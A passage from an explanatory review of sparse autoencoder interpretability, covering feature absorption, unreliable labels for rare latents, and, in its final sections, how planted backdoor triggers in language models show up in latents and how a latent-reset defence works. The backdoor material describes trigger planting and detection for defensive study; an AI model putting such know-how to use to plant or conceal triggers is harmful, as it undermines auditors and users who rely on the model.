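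In the first-letter tests on Gemma, absorption fell as more latents were active, which is consistent with the results for embedding models. But larger dictionaries had more absorption, which conflicts with those results. The conflict is greatest for dictionaries with 65,536 latents. With 128 active latents per text, these were among the best for the embedding models, yet with 100 active per token, Jin and colleagues still measured 19.1% absorption in the middle of Gemma. The two tests used different measures. A token inside a language model may also carry more features at once than a short text does in an embedding model, so a limit of about 100 active latents may be tighter for the language model.

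Peng and colleagues also looked for hierarchies without using labels, by checking which latents fire together. They found 114,762 parent-child pairs in the largest Gemini dictionary, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. This is good evidence that general and specific latents often coexist. The count doesn't measure how often they fail to coexist, because it would exclude a parent that has stopped firing on its child's cases.

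### What embedding models leave out

The embedding results show that dictionary learning can recover hierarchies from real, irregular representations of language. They can't show whether a dictionary would find "the in physics", because a whole-text vector has no separate entry for the word "the". They also can't show whether a latent affects the next word, and Peng and colleagues did nothing equivalent to switching off the "short" latent. The researchers name generative models' activations as a natural next step.

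In the city test, Peng and colleagues embedded questions such as "what continent is [city] in". Without the question, no dictionary of any size reliably had a latent that identified the continent. With either kind of model, a latent may seem to be missing because the model did not represent the concept on the inputs the researcher chose.

The labelled categories are also fairly large. Each prefix had to cover at least 100 of the 200,000 words, or 500 per million, while the invented conjunction, "the" in a question about physics, occurs 2.5 times per million tokens. The comparison is rough because the dictionaries trained on questions and passages rather than on lists of single words.

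### Orange birds and purple birds

Images offer much richer labels. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses bird photographs that people have labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape or breast pattern. The dictionaries have 128 to 4,096 latents and are trained on activations from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

The study matches each attribute to as many as three latents. It first picks the latent that best fits the images with the attribute, then picks each further latent to fit the images not yet covered. The group counts as active if any of its latents fires. This works when a concept has split into narrower cases, like capital and lowercase L, but it doesn't suit a conjunction such as "striped belly" whose parts have separate latents, because a group made of "striped" and "belly" would also fire on a striped wing.

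Another weakness of matching is that even an untrained dictionary scores better as it grows, because more latents give more chances of a lucky fit. The study subtracts this untrained baseline. It also tests the matches on 2,933 pairs of bird images in which an image generator has changed one attribute, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one. The matched latents should switch on or off with the attribute.

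For TopK dictionaries trained on CLIP, matching improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 latents, but the response to edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The fall was milder with DINOv2 and absent in some other designs. A latent can therefore correlate with a label without responding to the attribute itself. In a similar test on everyday scenes, the four images that most activated the latent for "sports ball" all had to do with tennis, and one contained no visible ball.

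The TopK dictionary that failed on purple underparts had 256 latents for 312 attributes, so some attributes had no latent of their own, and the rarest were the most likely to lack one. For cone-shaped bills and brown upperparts, all four images retrieved with the same dictionary were correct. This fits the explanation that purple underparts were too rare, but it is one example, and the study doesn't plot success against attribute frequency. The study trains a probe for every attribute but reports only their average score, so we can't tell whether CLIP represented purple underparts at all.

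A second error by this dictionary is more closely related to the problem of narrow conjunctions. For orange upperparts, three of the four retrieved birds were orange underneath instead. The latents had captured the colour but not its location, so they responded to only one condition of a two-part concept. Someone looking at the pictures without labels would see four orange birds and might miss the error.

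### Rare letters are not absorbed more

Rarity does not make every fault worse. In Gemma-2-2B, the rare letters Q, J and X had absorption rates below 10%, similar to or lower than those for common letters such as C and S. Jin and colleagues compared each letter's frequency with its absorption rate because their training penalty depends on how active latents are across a batch, and might have neglected rare features.

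Across the 26 letters, the correlation between frequency and absorption was 0.30 (p = 0.135), so absorption rose slightly with frequency if it changed at all. The rank correlation was 0.40 (p = 0.041). With so few letters, the true value of the first correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, which makes a strong tendency for rare letters to show more absorption unlikely, at least in this dictionary. Jin and colleagues describe the dictionary only as BatchTopK, so it is unclear whether they trained it with their own penalty.

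Rare letters might even be less prone to absorption, because its benefit depends on how common the child is, however common the parent is. With an L1 penalty, absorption lowers the penalty only on tokens where the child occurs. BatchTopK has no such penalty, but absorption lets another latent fire on those same tokens. A child also needs its own latent before it can absorb anything. Many words starting with S are common enough to have one, as "short" does, but few words starting with X are.

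A concept can have a low absorption rate without having a good latent. If a dictionary had no latent for the letter X, X tokens would count as absorbed only where some other latent clearly supplied the letter. The rate would be zero if the information were spread over many latents or lost in the reconstruction error. Absorption and missing latents are therefore separate problems, and they can depend on frequency in opposite ways.

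The three-part conjunction is like an extreme version of X. A dictionary could absorb it only with a latent for something even narrower, such as "the" in questions about magnetism. More likely, the conjunction has no latent at all.

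## Why labels for rare latents go wrong

If a dictionary has a latent for "the" in questions about physics, researchers still have to work out what it responds to. Dictionaries have far too many latents for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels and check them. Both steps need examples of the latent firing, and there are very few when a latent fires only a few times per million tokens.

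### From firings to a label

The research group EleutherAI published a labelling pipeline in July 2024, and Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, still runs a version of its code. The pipeline first runs the language model and its autoencoder over a large body of text and records where each latent fires. A second language model gets a few dozen of these passages, with the firing tokens marked, and writes a sentence or two about what they have in common. The pipeline then scores this label on other passages. There are four common ways to do so:

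- Simulation: a model reads the label and predicts the latent's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.
- Detection: a model reads the label and some whole passages, and picks out those on which it expects the latent to fire.
- Fuzzing: the passages have some tokens marked, and a model decides whether the label describes the marked tokens.
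- Generation: a model writes new passages to fit the label, and the score is the share on which the latent fires.

EleutherAI give the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, with perfect recall but low precision. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall. Simulation scoring favours the broad label, because a model that predicts a firing on every "stop" can still get a high correlation. Generation scoring penalises it much more, because a model asked for sentences with "stop" will often write ones without "don't" or "won't", and the latent doesn't fire on those. But generation scoring can miss that the second label is too narrow, since every sentence with "don't stop" makes the latent fire.

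When EleutherAI ran the generation test on 300 labels for GPT-2 latents, a significant fraction of the labels led to no sentences that made the latent fire. EleutherAI suspects that some of these labels left out critical context, though the model that wrote the sentences may also have caused some of the failures. In a clear case from *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia's label for one latent was about web development instructions. Texts written from that label gave zero activation, but texts about the programming language Dart, especially its Flutter package, activated the latent strongly.

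### One firing in ten million tokens

The number of examples depends on the latent's density and the amount of text. The first row of this table is for a latent that fires on one token in 10 million, the second for the invented three-part conjunction, and the third for the PLOS ONE latent that Bricken and colleagues found:

| Firings per million tokens | Expected firings in 10 million tokens | Expected firings in 1 billion tokens | Tokens needed for 20 firings, on average |
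|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 200 million |
| 2.5 | 25 | 2,500 | 8 million |
| 200 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

Even 100 firings may be less evidence than they seem. If ten come from each of ten documents, the labeller has only ten independent texts, and anything those documents share will look like part of the latent's meaning.

A label based on only a few examples can be too narrow because the examples may share irrelevant properties by chance. Suppose a labeller sees five texts on which a latent fires, and 100 irrelevant properties, such as British spelling or a mention of a university, each occur in half of all texts. If the properties are independent, on average about three will occur in all five examples. With 20 examples, the expected number falls to about 0.0001. A labeller with only a few examples can also miss part of what a latent does. A second meaning that accounts for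 5% of a latent's firings has a 77% chance of being absent from five examples and a 36% chance of being absent from 20.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives some direct evidence that rarity matters. The researchers trained a model to describe latents, then looked for the cause of failure in 100 descriptions that had received the lowest score. They attributed 18% of the failures to latents that fire on fewer than 0.001% of inputs, which are hard to describe from so few examples. They attributed 43.5% to the poor quality of the existing machine-written labels that had served as the correct answers. Because the sample included only failures, these figures don't show how often labels for rare latents are right.

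*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that the corpus determines which latents researchers can score, and calls the resulting selection bias small. For rare latents it could be large. A latent that fires only on physics questions would almost never fire in a corpus of film reviews, and one that fires only on a secret trigger phrase would never fire unless the corpus contained that phrase.

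### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a latent fires once per million tokens, and its label covers every firing but also 0.1% of all other tokens. Researchers usually test labels on a sample in which firings are far more common than in ordinary text, and report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on firings and on non-firings. This label would score (100% + 99.9%)/2, or 99.95%. But in a million tokens of ordinary text, it would cover about 1,000 tokens on which the latent doesn't fire and only one on which it does.

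In general, if p is the latent's density, r the share of firings that the label covers, and a the share of other tokens that it wrongly covers, the share of correct alarms is:

rp / (rp + a(1 − p))

For half of the alarms to be right in this example, a would have to be about one in a million. A typical test can't measure a value that small. EleutherAI's detection test draws 20 random passages on which the latent doesn't fire. If the label wrongly covered 0.1% of such passages, the test would have only a 2% chance of including even one mistake. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 passages.

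Testing on text with the natural share of firings does not help if the score is plain accuracy, because a label that matched no tokens would still be right on 99.9999% of them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) measured this effect with an idealised neuron that matched a concept exactly. Adding wrong cases to the concept lowered accuracy by 0.50 on the most balanced data, but by at most 0.0001 when firings were rarest. Correlation still fell by about 0.15 on rare concepts, so it is a better score. Even with correlation, a language model would have to judge 8 million tokens of ordinary text to cover 20 firings of the three-part conjunction.

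A label can also score well for reasons that have little to do with its content. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. The software used different rules to mark passages with and without a firing, so passages without one averaged 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for passages with one. A rule that counted marks, and was given the number in the non-firing passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

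These models did not appear to be counting marks, and the labels contained information. On passages without such clues, a scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the right labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. Published rankings of dictionaries may therefore still be right, but Chen's results show that a fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label unless researchers also report what a rule could score without using the label.

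### Changing one condition at a time

The base-rate problem is worst for conjunctions, because a label that leaves out one condition still applies every time the latent fires. Using the invented frequencies from the first section, we compare three labels on single tokens for a latent that represents "the" in physics text. The hard negatives in the last column are half "the" in other texts and half other words in physics texts.

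| Label | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Share of alarms correct in ordinary text | Balanced accuracy, hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.975 | 0.5% | 0.75 |
| physics text | 0.998 | 5% | 0.75 |
| "the" in physics text | 1 | 100% | 1 |

All three labels score very well against random negatives, even though 199 of every 200 positive predictions from the first one are false. In a small test, their scores might be identical, because a sample of 20 random tokens used as negatives has a 36% chance of not including "the".

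Detection and fuzzing can each expose one of the two incomplete labels. Detection would give the label "the" a poor score, because most random 32-token passages contain that word. EleutherAI's original version of fuzzing puts its wrong marks on other words in passages where the latent fires, which exposes the label "physics text". But neither test would expose the label "the in physics text" for a latent that fires on "the" only in questions about physics. Fewer than 1% of random passages fit this label, and in fuzzing every marked passage already contains a question about physics. The label would score almost perfectly on both tests, even though the latent would fire in only 1% of the cases that fit it.

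A set of inputs that differ in one condition can separate these labels. The topic and the question have to come before the marked word, because its activation vector depends only on that word and earlier ones. The last three columns show whether each label predicts a firing on the word in bold:

| Test input | What changed | "the" | "the" in physics text | "the" in a question about physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
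| In quantum physics, why does **the** electron … | nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| In quantum physics, why does **an** electron … | the word | no | no | no |
| In quantum physics, this is why **the** electron … | the question | yes | yes | no |
| In French baking, why does **the** dough … | the topic | yes | no | no |
| In classical mechanics, when is **the** pendulum … | only the wording | yes | yes | yes |

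If the latent fires only on the first and last inputs, the third label is the best. The last input tests for the opposite error, since a latent that required the word "quantum" would not fire on it. A real test would need many sentences of each kind but no further natural firings, so it suits rare latents well.

Researchers can only use such a test to check conditions they have thought of. A researcher who believes that a latent responds to "the" in physics might never try removing the question. Several groups have therefore looked for hard negatives automatically. EleutherAI tried texts on which a latent with a similar decoder direction fires, but considered its version incomplete because it did not fully account for latents that fire together. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) chose sentences that closely resemble the firing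 examples. They found that labels tend to be too broad, and that these sentences exposed biases in existing methods.

Another approach is to have a language model write counterexamples, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* for latents that seemed to track reasoning. Texts that imitated the style of reasoning without containing any could activate these latents, and none qualified as a genuine detector of reasoning. The latents had seemed to track reasoning because reasoning and its typical phrases nearly always occur together in ordinary text.

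### One label for a hundred latents

A broad label also makes it hard to find a particular latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 latents that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 101 latents were labelled "plural nouns". Their notes show that some of these latents were narrower than the label, with conditions such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts" that the label leaves out.

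The number 101 overstates the problem somewhat, because the latents come from two models and 18 layers. A model may well represent plural nouns in many layers, so the same label could be correct for latents in different layers. But even at a single location, ten latents had the label "she".

McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a latent with its closest neighbours. A judge reads the latent's label and two texts, one on which only the latent fires and one on which only the neighbour fires, and picks the text that the label fits better. A label that is equally true of both would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet tried the score with a language model as the judge. McCann suggests choosing neighbours by how often they fire on the same texts, but latents for "the in physics" and "the in cookery" would hardly ever do so. They would therefore not count as neighbours, even though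 the label "the" fails to distinguish them. Comparing decoder directions would be more likely to find this pair.

### When similar text does not activate the latent

So far we have judged labels by their latents, but a latent may itself be unreliable, firing on some texts and missing others just like them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels. For each latent, they searched a sample of 2 million tokens and collected 15 passages on which it fires. GPT-4.1-mini read these and wrote ten new passages with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

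Most latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million did well on the test. But of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. To check whether the new passages were at fault, people compared passages that had failed to activate a latent, and others that had activated it, with real examples of its firing, without knowing which had failed. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated the latent.

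Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption would produce this pattern, but so would a condition that nobody noticed. Suppose a latent fires on "the" only in questions about physics, and neither the language model nor the human raters notice that every example is a question. New passages without questions will then seem to fit the latent but won't activate it. Low sensitivity shows that the latent's apparent meaning is wrong somewhere, but not whether the latent has arbitrary gaps or the model and raters missed a condition.

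One result from the preliminary experiments suggests that labels lose conditions. When Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a machine-written label along with the examples, the passages it wrote were less likely to activate the latent. After reading some of them, they concluded that the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

The test excluded rare latents. A latent needed 15 examples in 2 million tokens to be included, so it had to fire about 7.5 times per million, three times as often as the three-part conjunction. Tian and colleagues also dropped latents that stopped firing when they cut the examples to about 20 tokens, which would remove many that depend on a longer context. Together these filters excluded 79% of the latents they sampled from the largest dictionaries. Among the rest, sensitivity hardly varied with frequency (correlation −0.06), but this may not hold for much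 rarer latents.

### Experts against automatic scores

Human judgment might correct unreliable scores. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this and tested it on a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-9B. Each latent came with 20 firing examples, labels from three language models, and three scores per label. Three experts each inspected a selection of latents and sorted them into categories, including "well-explained", "missed context" (the labels omit context such as topic or tone) and "noisy activation" (the examples have no coherent pattern). A classifier then extended each expert's judgments to the whole dictionary.

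The researchers compared the results with a reference set of 233 latents, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. A simple procedure that used only scores classified 58% of the noisy latents in this set as well-explained and only 10% as noisy, while the experts recognised 67% to 87% of them as noisy. Across the whole dictionary, the experts classified 45% to 51% of latents as well-explained and nearly all the rest as noise. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the dictionary rather than from the labels.

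This conclusion is less secure for rare conjunctions. If nobody spots the condition a latent responds to, the latent will seem to fire on unrelated texts, so people will tend to classify it as noise. The missed-context category, which would include a "the in physics" latent labeled only "the", was also the hardest to measure. The experts each found only two or three examples by hand, and after the classifier extended their judgments, their totals ranged from 243 to 731. The classifier's judgments agreed poorly with the reference set.

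The experts were most useful when they compared latents directly. One latent fired on words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Both labels were accurate, and only reading the two sets of examples together showed that the first latent excluded "state". The S latent that did not fire on "short" was a similar case.

### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

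Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked labels by writing their own test inputs. They used the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with public dictionaries of about 32,000 latents per layer and machine-written labels, to try to reproduce the main results of Templeton and colleagues. They reproduced the basic findings. For example, a coffee latent in layer 18 also fired on German and Japanese text about coffee, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink.

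Simple tests showed that other labels were too narrow. A latent in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", so the latent seems to represent the letters "coff". Another latent, whose label was about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on "exposure" in photography.

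One latent that Ronge and colleagues tested was a real conjunction with a misleading label. It was labeled as responding to references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee. When they varied the drink and the surrounding words separately, the latent did not fire on "coffee" alone, but it fired after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison" and "drank poison". It depended on the surrounding phrase rather than the drink. People in ordinary text mostly drink coffee or wine, so corpus examples would hardly ever have separated the two.

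Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels could distinguish five coffee latents in layer 18. For each label, they chose ten words that should fit it best, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and measured all five latents on them. The latent with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five lists. These tests used words largely without context, which may not suit latents that depend on it. The researchers also chose their examples to show that failures are easy to find, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

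### Chance findings among thousands of latents

Testing many latents also risks producing perfect scores by chance. A judge who guessed at random whether a latent fired in each of ten passages, five with a firing and five without, would get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, that would give about 32 perfect scores. Longer tests can avoid this for common latents, but a rare latent may have only five firings.

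Statisticians handle such problems by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are wrong. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this for latents that might help classify film reviews as positive or negative. The method gives each latent an artificial copy, a "knockoff", with the same correlations to the other latents but no link to the reviews' sentiment. It then trains a classifier on the real latents and the copies together. Each latent's statistic W is the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A useless latent is equally likely to have a positive or a negative W, so the number of strongly negative values estimates how many of the strongly positive ones arose by chance.

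The threshold t is the lowest value for which:

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied the test to 512 latents of the small model Pythia-70M and kept 129. Since 12/129 is just under 0.1, at most 11 latents can have had a W below the negative threshold. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because the test measures only whether a latent helps to predict sentiment, and a good latent for base64 should fail it. The guarantee also assumes that latent activations roughly follow a bell curve, but most latents are zero on most inputs.

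The method is even less suited to rare latents. Enkhbayar tested only the 512 latents with the highest average activation out of 32,768, and acknowledges that this may miss rare but important ones. The reviews came from 4,096 short texts and, at 20 tokens each, a latent for the three-part conjunction would be expected to fire only 0.2 times across all of them. The method also can't confirm such a latent on its own, because the 1 in the formula's numerator means it must select at least ten latents or none.

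### Labels from a latent's effects

Researchers can label a latent by the next words it favours instead of by when it fires. They can calculate these words from the weights, so they need no examples of the latent firing. EleutherAI describe a latent that fired on a seemingly random mixture of function words and punctuation, but favoured the words "her", "she" and "herself". Given these words, the labelling model could correctly describe the latent as promoting feminine pronouns.

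*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared output-based labels with labels from the strongest firing examples. The output-based labels were generally better at describing a latent's effect on the generated text, but usually worse at predicting when it fires. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) similarly found that scoring labels by the effects of changing a latent could explain latents that the other scores missed.

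In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) counted the latents that have a clear effect on particular words. To qualify, a latent's ten most favoured tokens had to be similar in spelling and meaning, and its effect had to be concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of latents in two Gemma-2 models met these criteria, though the figure depends on the thresholds. Latents for narrow conjunctions may meet them less often than average. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for "the" in gravitation and field theory. It favours "gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime", which are not spelled alike, so it would probably not meet the criteria.

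The words this latent favours would still be a good clue to its topic, but not to its other conditions. A latent for field theory in general could favour the same words, so the list would not show that this one fires only on "the". A condition such as "inside a question" might not affect the next word at all. A latent's effects are also harder to verify when it rarely fires. Liu and Deng confirmed their labels by switching latents off and measuring how the scores of the favoured tokens changed, but this requires a prompt on which the latent is active. A rare latent's decoder direction may also be inaccurate if the autoencoder had few examples to learn from.

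Tests of effect-based labels often leave out rare latents, which need such labels most. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) explains latents of image models by showing what changes when each one is strengthened or weakened, but its benchmark excludes dead and almost dead latents, much as a density cut-off would.

A rare latent's effects on the model's output are more useful for finding inputs that activate it than for labelling it. The study of output-centric descriptions used these effects to find inputs that activate supposedly dead latents in Gemma-2 dictionaries. If a latent makes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" more likely, a researcher can write a few hundred varied passages about field theory and see where it fires, instead of searching a billion tokens of ordinary text. The researcher can then use those firings to choose which conditions to vary one at a time.

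## Searching for behaviour that appears only under a trigger

Researchers can also test methods for finding rare latents by planting a rare condition in a model. They train the model to do something specific when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual sequence of words, and to behave normally otherwise. Security researchers call this a backdoor.

A model with a working backdoor must distinguish inputs that contain the trigger from inputs that don't, because it behaves differently on them, whereas nobody knows whether language models have a feature for a natural conjunction such as "the" in questions about physics. The trigger almost never appears in ordinary text, but the experimenters know what it is, so they can write thousands of inputs that contain it and check which latents respond. Backdoors are easier to look for than natural conjunctions in one respect, because experimenters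 train a backdoor until it has a large effect on the output, while a natural conjunction may only make a few next words slightly more likely.

A planted trigger can also be too rare for the model to learn. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) ran early tests on Apertus, a family of language models. Its training text included 50 conversations, repeated twice, in which a trigger led to a response in German. The released models did not reliably respond to the trigger, probably because there were so few examples.

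### Detecting a trigger and controlling its effect

For their main experiments, published in September 2026, Antoun and colleagues used Gaperon, a family of English-French models with two harmless backdoors. One fixed sequence of words makes the models continue an English prompt in French, and another makes them continue in German. The researchers already knew both triggers and used them to choose latents, so the study tests whether dictionaries represent a trigger, not whether someone could discover it.

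They trained dictionaries on a layer's attention output, its MLP output, and the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer adds to. To find latents that respond to a trigger, they compared activations on the trigger's last token in 5,000 prompts with activations on 10,000 translation prompts and 100,000 ordinary documents. The translation prompts served as hard negatives, because a latent for producing French might also fire on a request for a French translation.

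They then intervened on the ten latents with the highest F1 scores. In the first test, they replaced the model's activation vectors with the dictionary's reconstruction, set the ten latents to zero, and counted how often the model still switched language on 100 triggered prompts. In the second, they added one latent's direction to the activations on 100 prompts without the trigger and counted how often the model switched anyway. These are results for six analyses of layer 15 in the model with 8 billion parameters:

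| Trigger | Source of the vectors | F1 of the best latent | Switches, all latents on | Switches, ten latents off | Switches without the trigger, one latent strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | attention | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| French | residual stream | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| German | attention | 1.000 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 94% | 90% | 0% |
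| German | residual stream | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

In each of the six analyses, one latent detects the trigger almost perfectly, but only the latents from the residual stream control the behaviour. This is probably because the attention and MLP outputs of one layer are each just one of many contributions added to the residual stream. If earlier layers have already added information about the trigger, removing a copy of it from one later output leaves the original in the stream.

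A dictionary can contain a latent that detects the trigger even when its reconstruction doesn't preserve the triggered behaviour. In two other residual-stream dictionaries for the same layer, one latent detected the French trigger perfectly. But when the researchers replaced the activation vectors with the reconstruction, the model never switched to French, even with every latent left on. They excluded such cases from the first test, since switching off a latent cannot suppress behaviour that has already disappeared.

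These results fit the path the same research group had earlier traced for the French trigger. Attention heads in early layers combine the trigger's words at its last token, the residual stream carries the result through the middle layers, and the MLP in the final layer turns it into a preference for French words. Antoun and colleagues therefore distinguish latents that detect the trigger, latents that route its effect through the model, and latents that read out the result.

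The readout latents appear in the last layer. The best one for French fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was 19%, and the tokens it promoted were mostly common French function words. Switching off the three candidates in this layer did not suppress the behaviour (the French rate went from 71% to 77%), and strengthening any of them produced French on at most 3% of prompts. They seem to reflect the output language after it has been determined.

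Gradient attribution, a common shortcut, would have marked the three readout latents as important. It quickly estimates the effect of switching a latent off by multiplying the latent's activation by the rate at which a chosen output score changes with it. It ranked the three latents among the 20 most influential on 68% to 92% of prompts. Attribution scores can therefore narrow down the candidates, but researchers still have to change the latents and see what the model does.

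Strengthening a latent in the German tests almost never made the model write German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the training text. But a dictionary they trained without any trigger text had a latent that made the model write German on 93% of untriggered prompts, which counts against this explanation. A single direction can therefore be enough to make the model write German, but the latents that best detect the German trigger do not have this effect.

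The same latent was also the best detector for both triggers in the residual-stream dictionary from the table, with an F1 of 0.999 each time. It could score this well on both because the negative examples for one trigger did not include prompts with the other. Someone who tested only the French trigger could easily label the latent "French trigger", although it responds just as reliably to the German one. In the larger model, 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare had latents that detected both triggers well. The smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, had no such latents in ten layers.

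### How much the dictionary needs to see

The dictionaries in the table were trained on text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger. In Gaperon's usual mixture, about 0.02% did. When dictionaries were trained at this lower rate, the best one for layer 15 still had a latent with an F1 of 0.95 for the French trigger, but the median across dictionaries fell from 1.00 to 0.32. In layer 26, even the best score fell from 0.87 to 0.30. Adding examples of a rare condition to the training text can therefore improve these scores a great deal, but doing so requires knowing the condition in advance.

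Antoun and colleagues also trained dictionaries on text with no triggers, to approximate an audit where the trigger is unknown. Some latents in layer 15 still detected the triggers well, with an F1 of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. The latents in layer 26 were weak detectors, but switching off the chosen ones lowered the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%.

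Dictionaries can therefore contain useful latents for a trigger that never appeared in their training text. But the researchers used triggered prompts to rank the latents. A real auditor would not have that ranking and would need another way to pick a handful of latents out of tens of thousands.

### A two-by-two test for the conjunction

A latent that fires on triggered inputs may be responding to the trigger's words, as it would in a model with no backdoor. It may also reflect a change that backdoor training made to how the model processes every input. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (August 2026) separated these possibilities in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* by running a clean model and an altered one on inputs with and without the trigger.

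Their models sort texts into categories, such as news topics, and the backdoor makes them choose a target category that the attacker wants. For each of the four combinations, the researchers calculated a margin g, which is the model's score for the target category minus its score for the correct one. The interaction is:

g(altered, trigger) − g(altered, no trigger) − g(clean, trigger) + g(clean, no trigger)

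This has the same form as the earlier test for whether "the" and physics have a joint effect on the next word. For a backdoor in Gemma-2-9B with an ordinary phrase as its trigger, the margins changed as follows, compared with the clean model on inputs without the trigger:

| | No trigger | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean weights | 0 | +0.5 |
| Altered weights | 0.0 | +18.7 |

The interaction is 18.7 − 0.0 − 0.5 + 0 = 18.2, or 97% of the total shift. It multiplies the odds of the target category against the correct one by about 80 million. The interaction made up 87% of the shift when the trigger was a rare token, and 89% when it was a particular style of sentence. All three percentages are for attacks that change the labels of the triggered training examples.

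The interaction shows that the effect requires both the altered weights and the trigger. The effect therefore can't be explained by the phrase already favouring the target category in the clean model, or by a general bias towards that category in the altered one. But the interaction could be just as large if one word of the phrase were enough, so it doesn't show that every part of the trigger is needed. To test whether the effect requires several parts of the phrase together, researchers would have to keep the altered weights fixed and apply the formula to those parts.

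### Four patterns among the latents

To connect the shift to latents, Zeng and colleagues calculated each latent's contribution to the margin by multiplying its activation by how strongly its direction favours the target category over the correct one. In each setting, they kept the about 60 latents whose contributions changed most between the clean model without the trigger and the altered model with it, and classified these by their average activations. The table shows one example of each type. The last column applies the interaction formula to the activations.

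| Type | Clean, no trigger | Clean, trigger | Altered, no trigger | Altered, trigger | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | −12.3 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 25.7 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.3 |

The first latent is almost inactive unless both conditions hold, as expected of a detector for a rare conjunction. But the mixed latent has a much larger interaction. Zeng and colleagues classify it as mixed because their rule for the interaction type requires the activation to more than double, and 52.9 is less than twice 28.7. This latent is strongly active on inputs without the trigger, so a label based on ordinary text could describe its usual meaning correctly without revealing the backdoor. The suppressed latent would be just as hard to recognise, because only the trigger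 makes it stop firing.

The most common type of latent depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. When the attacker changed labels, 47% of the selected latents were of the interaction type, the largest group in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. When the attacker added the trigger only to examples already in the target category, 46% were mixed and 21% were of the interaction type, and mixed latents were the largest group in all 27 combinations. A search for latents that are inactive on ordinary text would therefore miss many of the latents that carry the second kind of backdoor.

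The researchers needed the trigger for all of this analysis, but they also tested a defence that requires knowing neither the trigger nor the target category. It compares latent activations on a set of clean inputs with those on the inputs to be protected. It then picks the latents that differ most relative to their normal variation and resets them to values from a reference model. With a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the backdoors succeeded on at most 15.4% of triggered inputs in any setting, and on less than 6% in most settings. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed.

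This comparison works only if triggered inputs make up enough of the protected set. If every protected input contained the trigger, the average activation of the interaction latent in the table would rise by 13.7 in the altered model. If only one input in 100,000 did, it would rise by about 0.00014, which ordinary variation would easily hide. For each backdoor, Zeng and colleagues also reported the lowest success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy, and finding the setting that gives this rate requires triggered inputs to test on. The defence can remove a backdoor's effect from a batch of suspicious inputs, but it can't be used to find the first suspicious input.

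### Latents that different backdoors share

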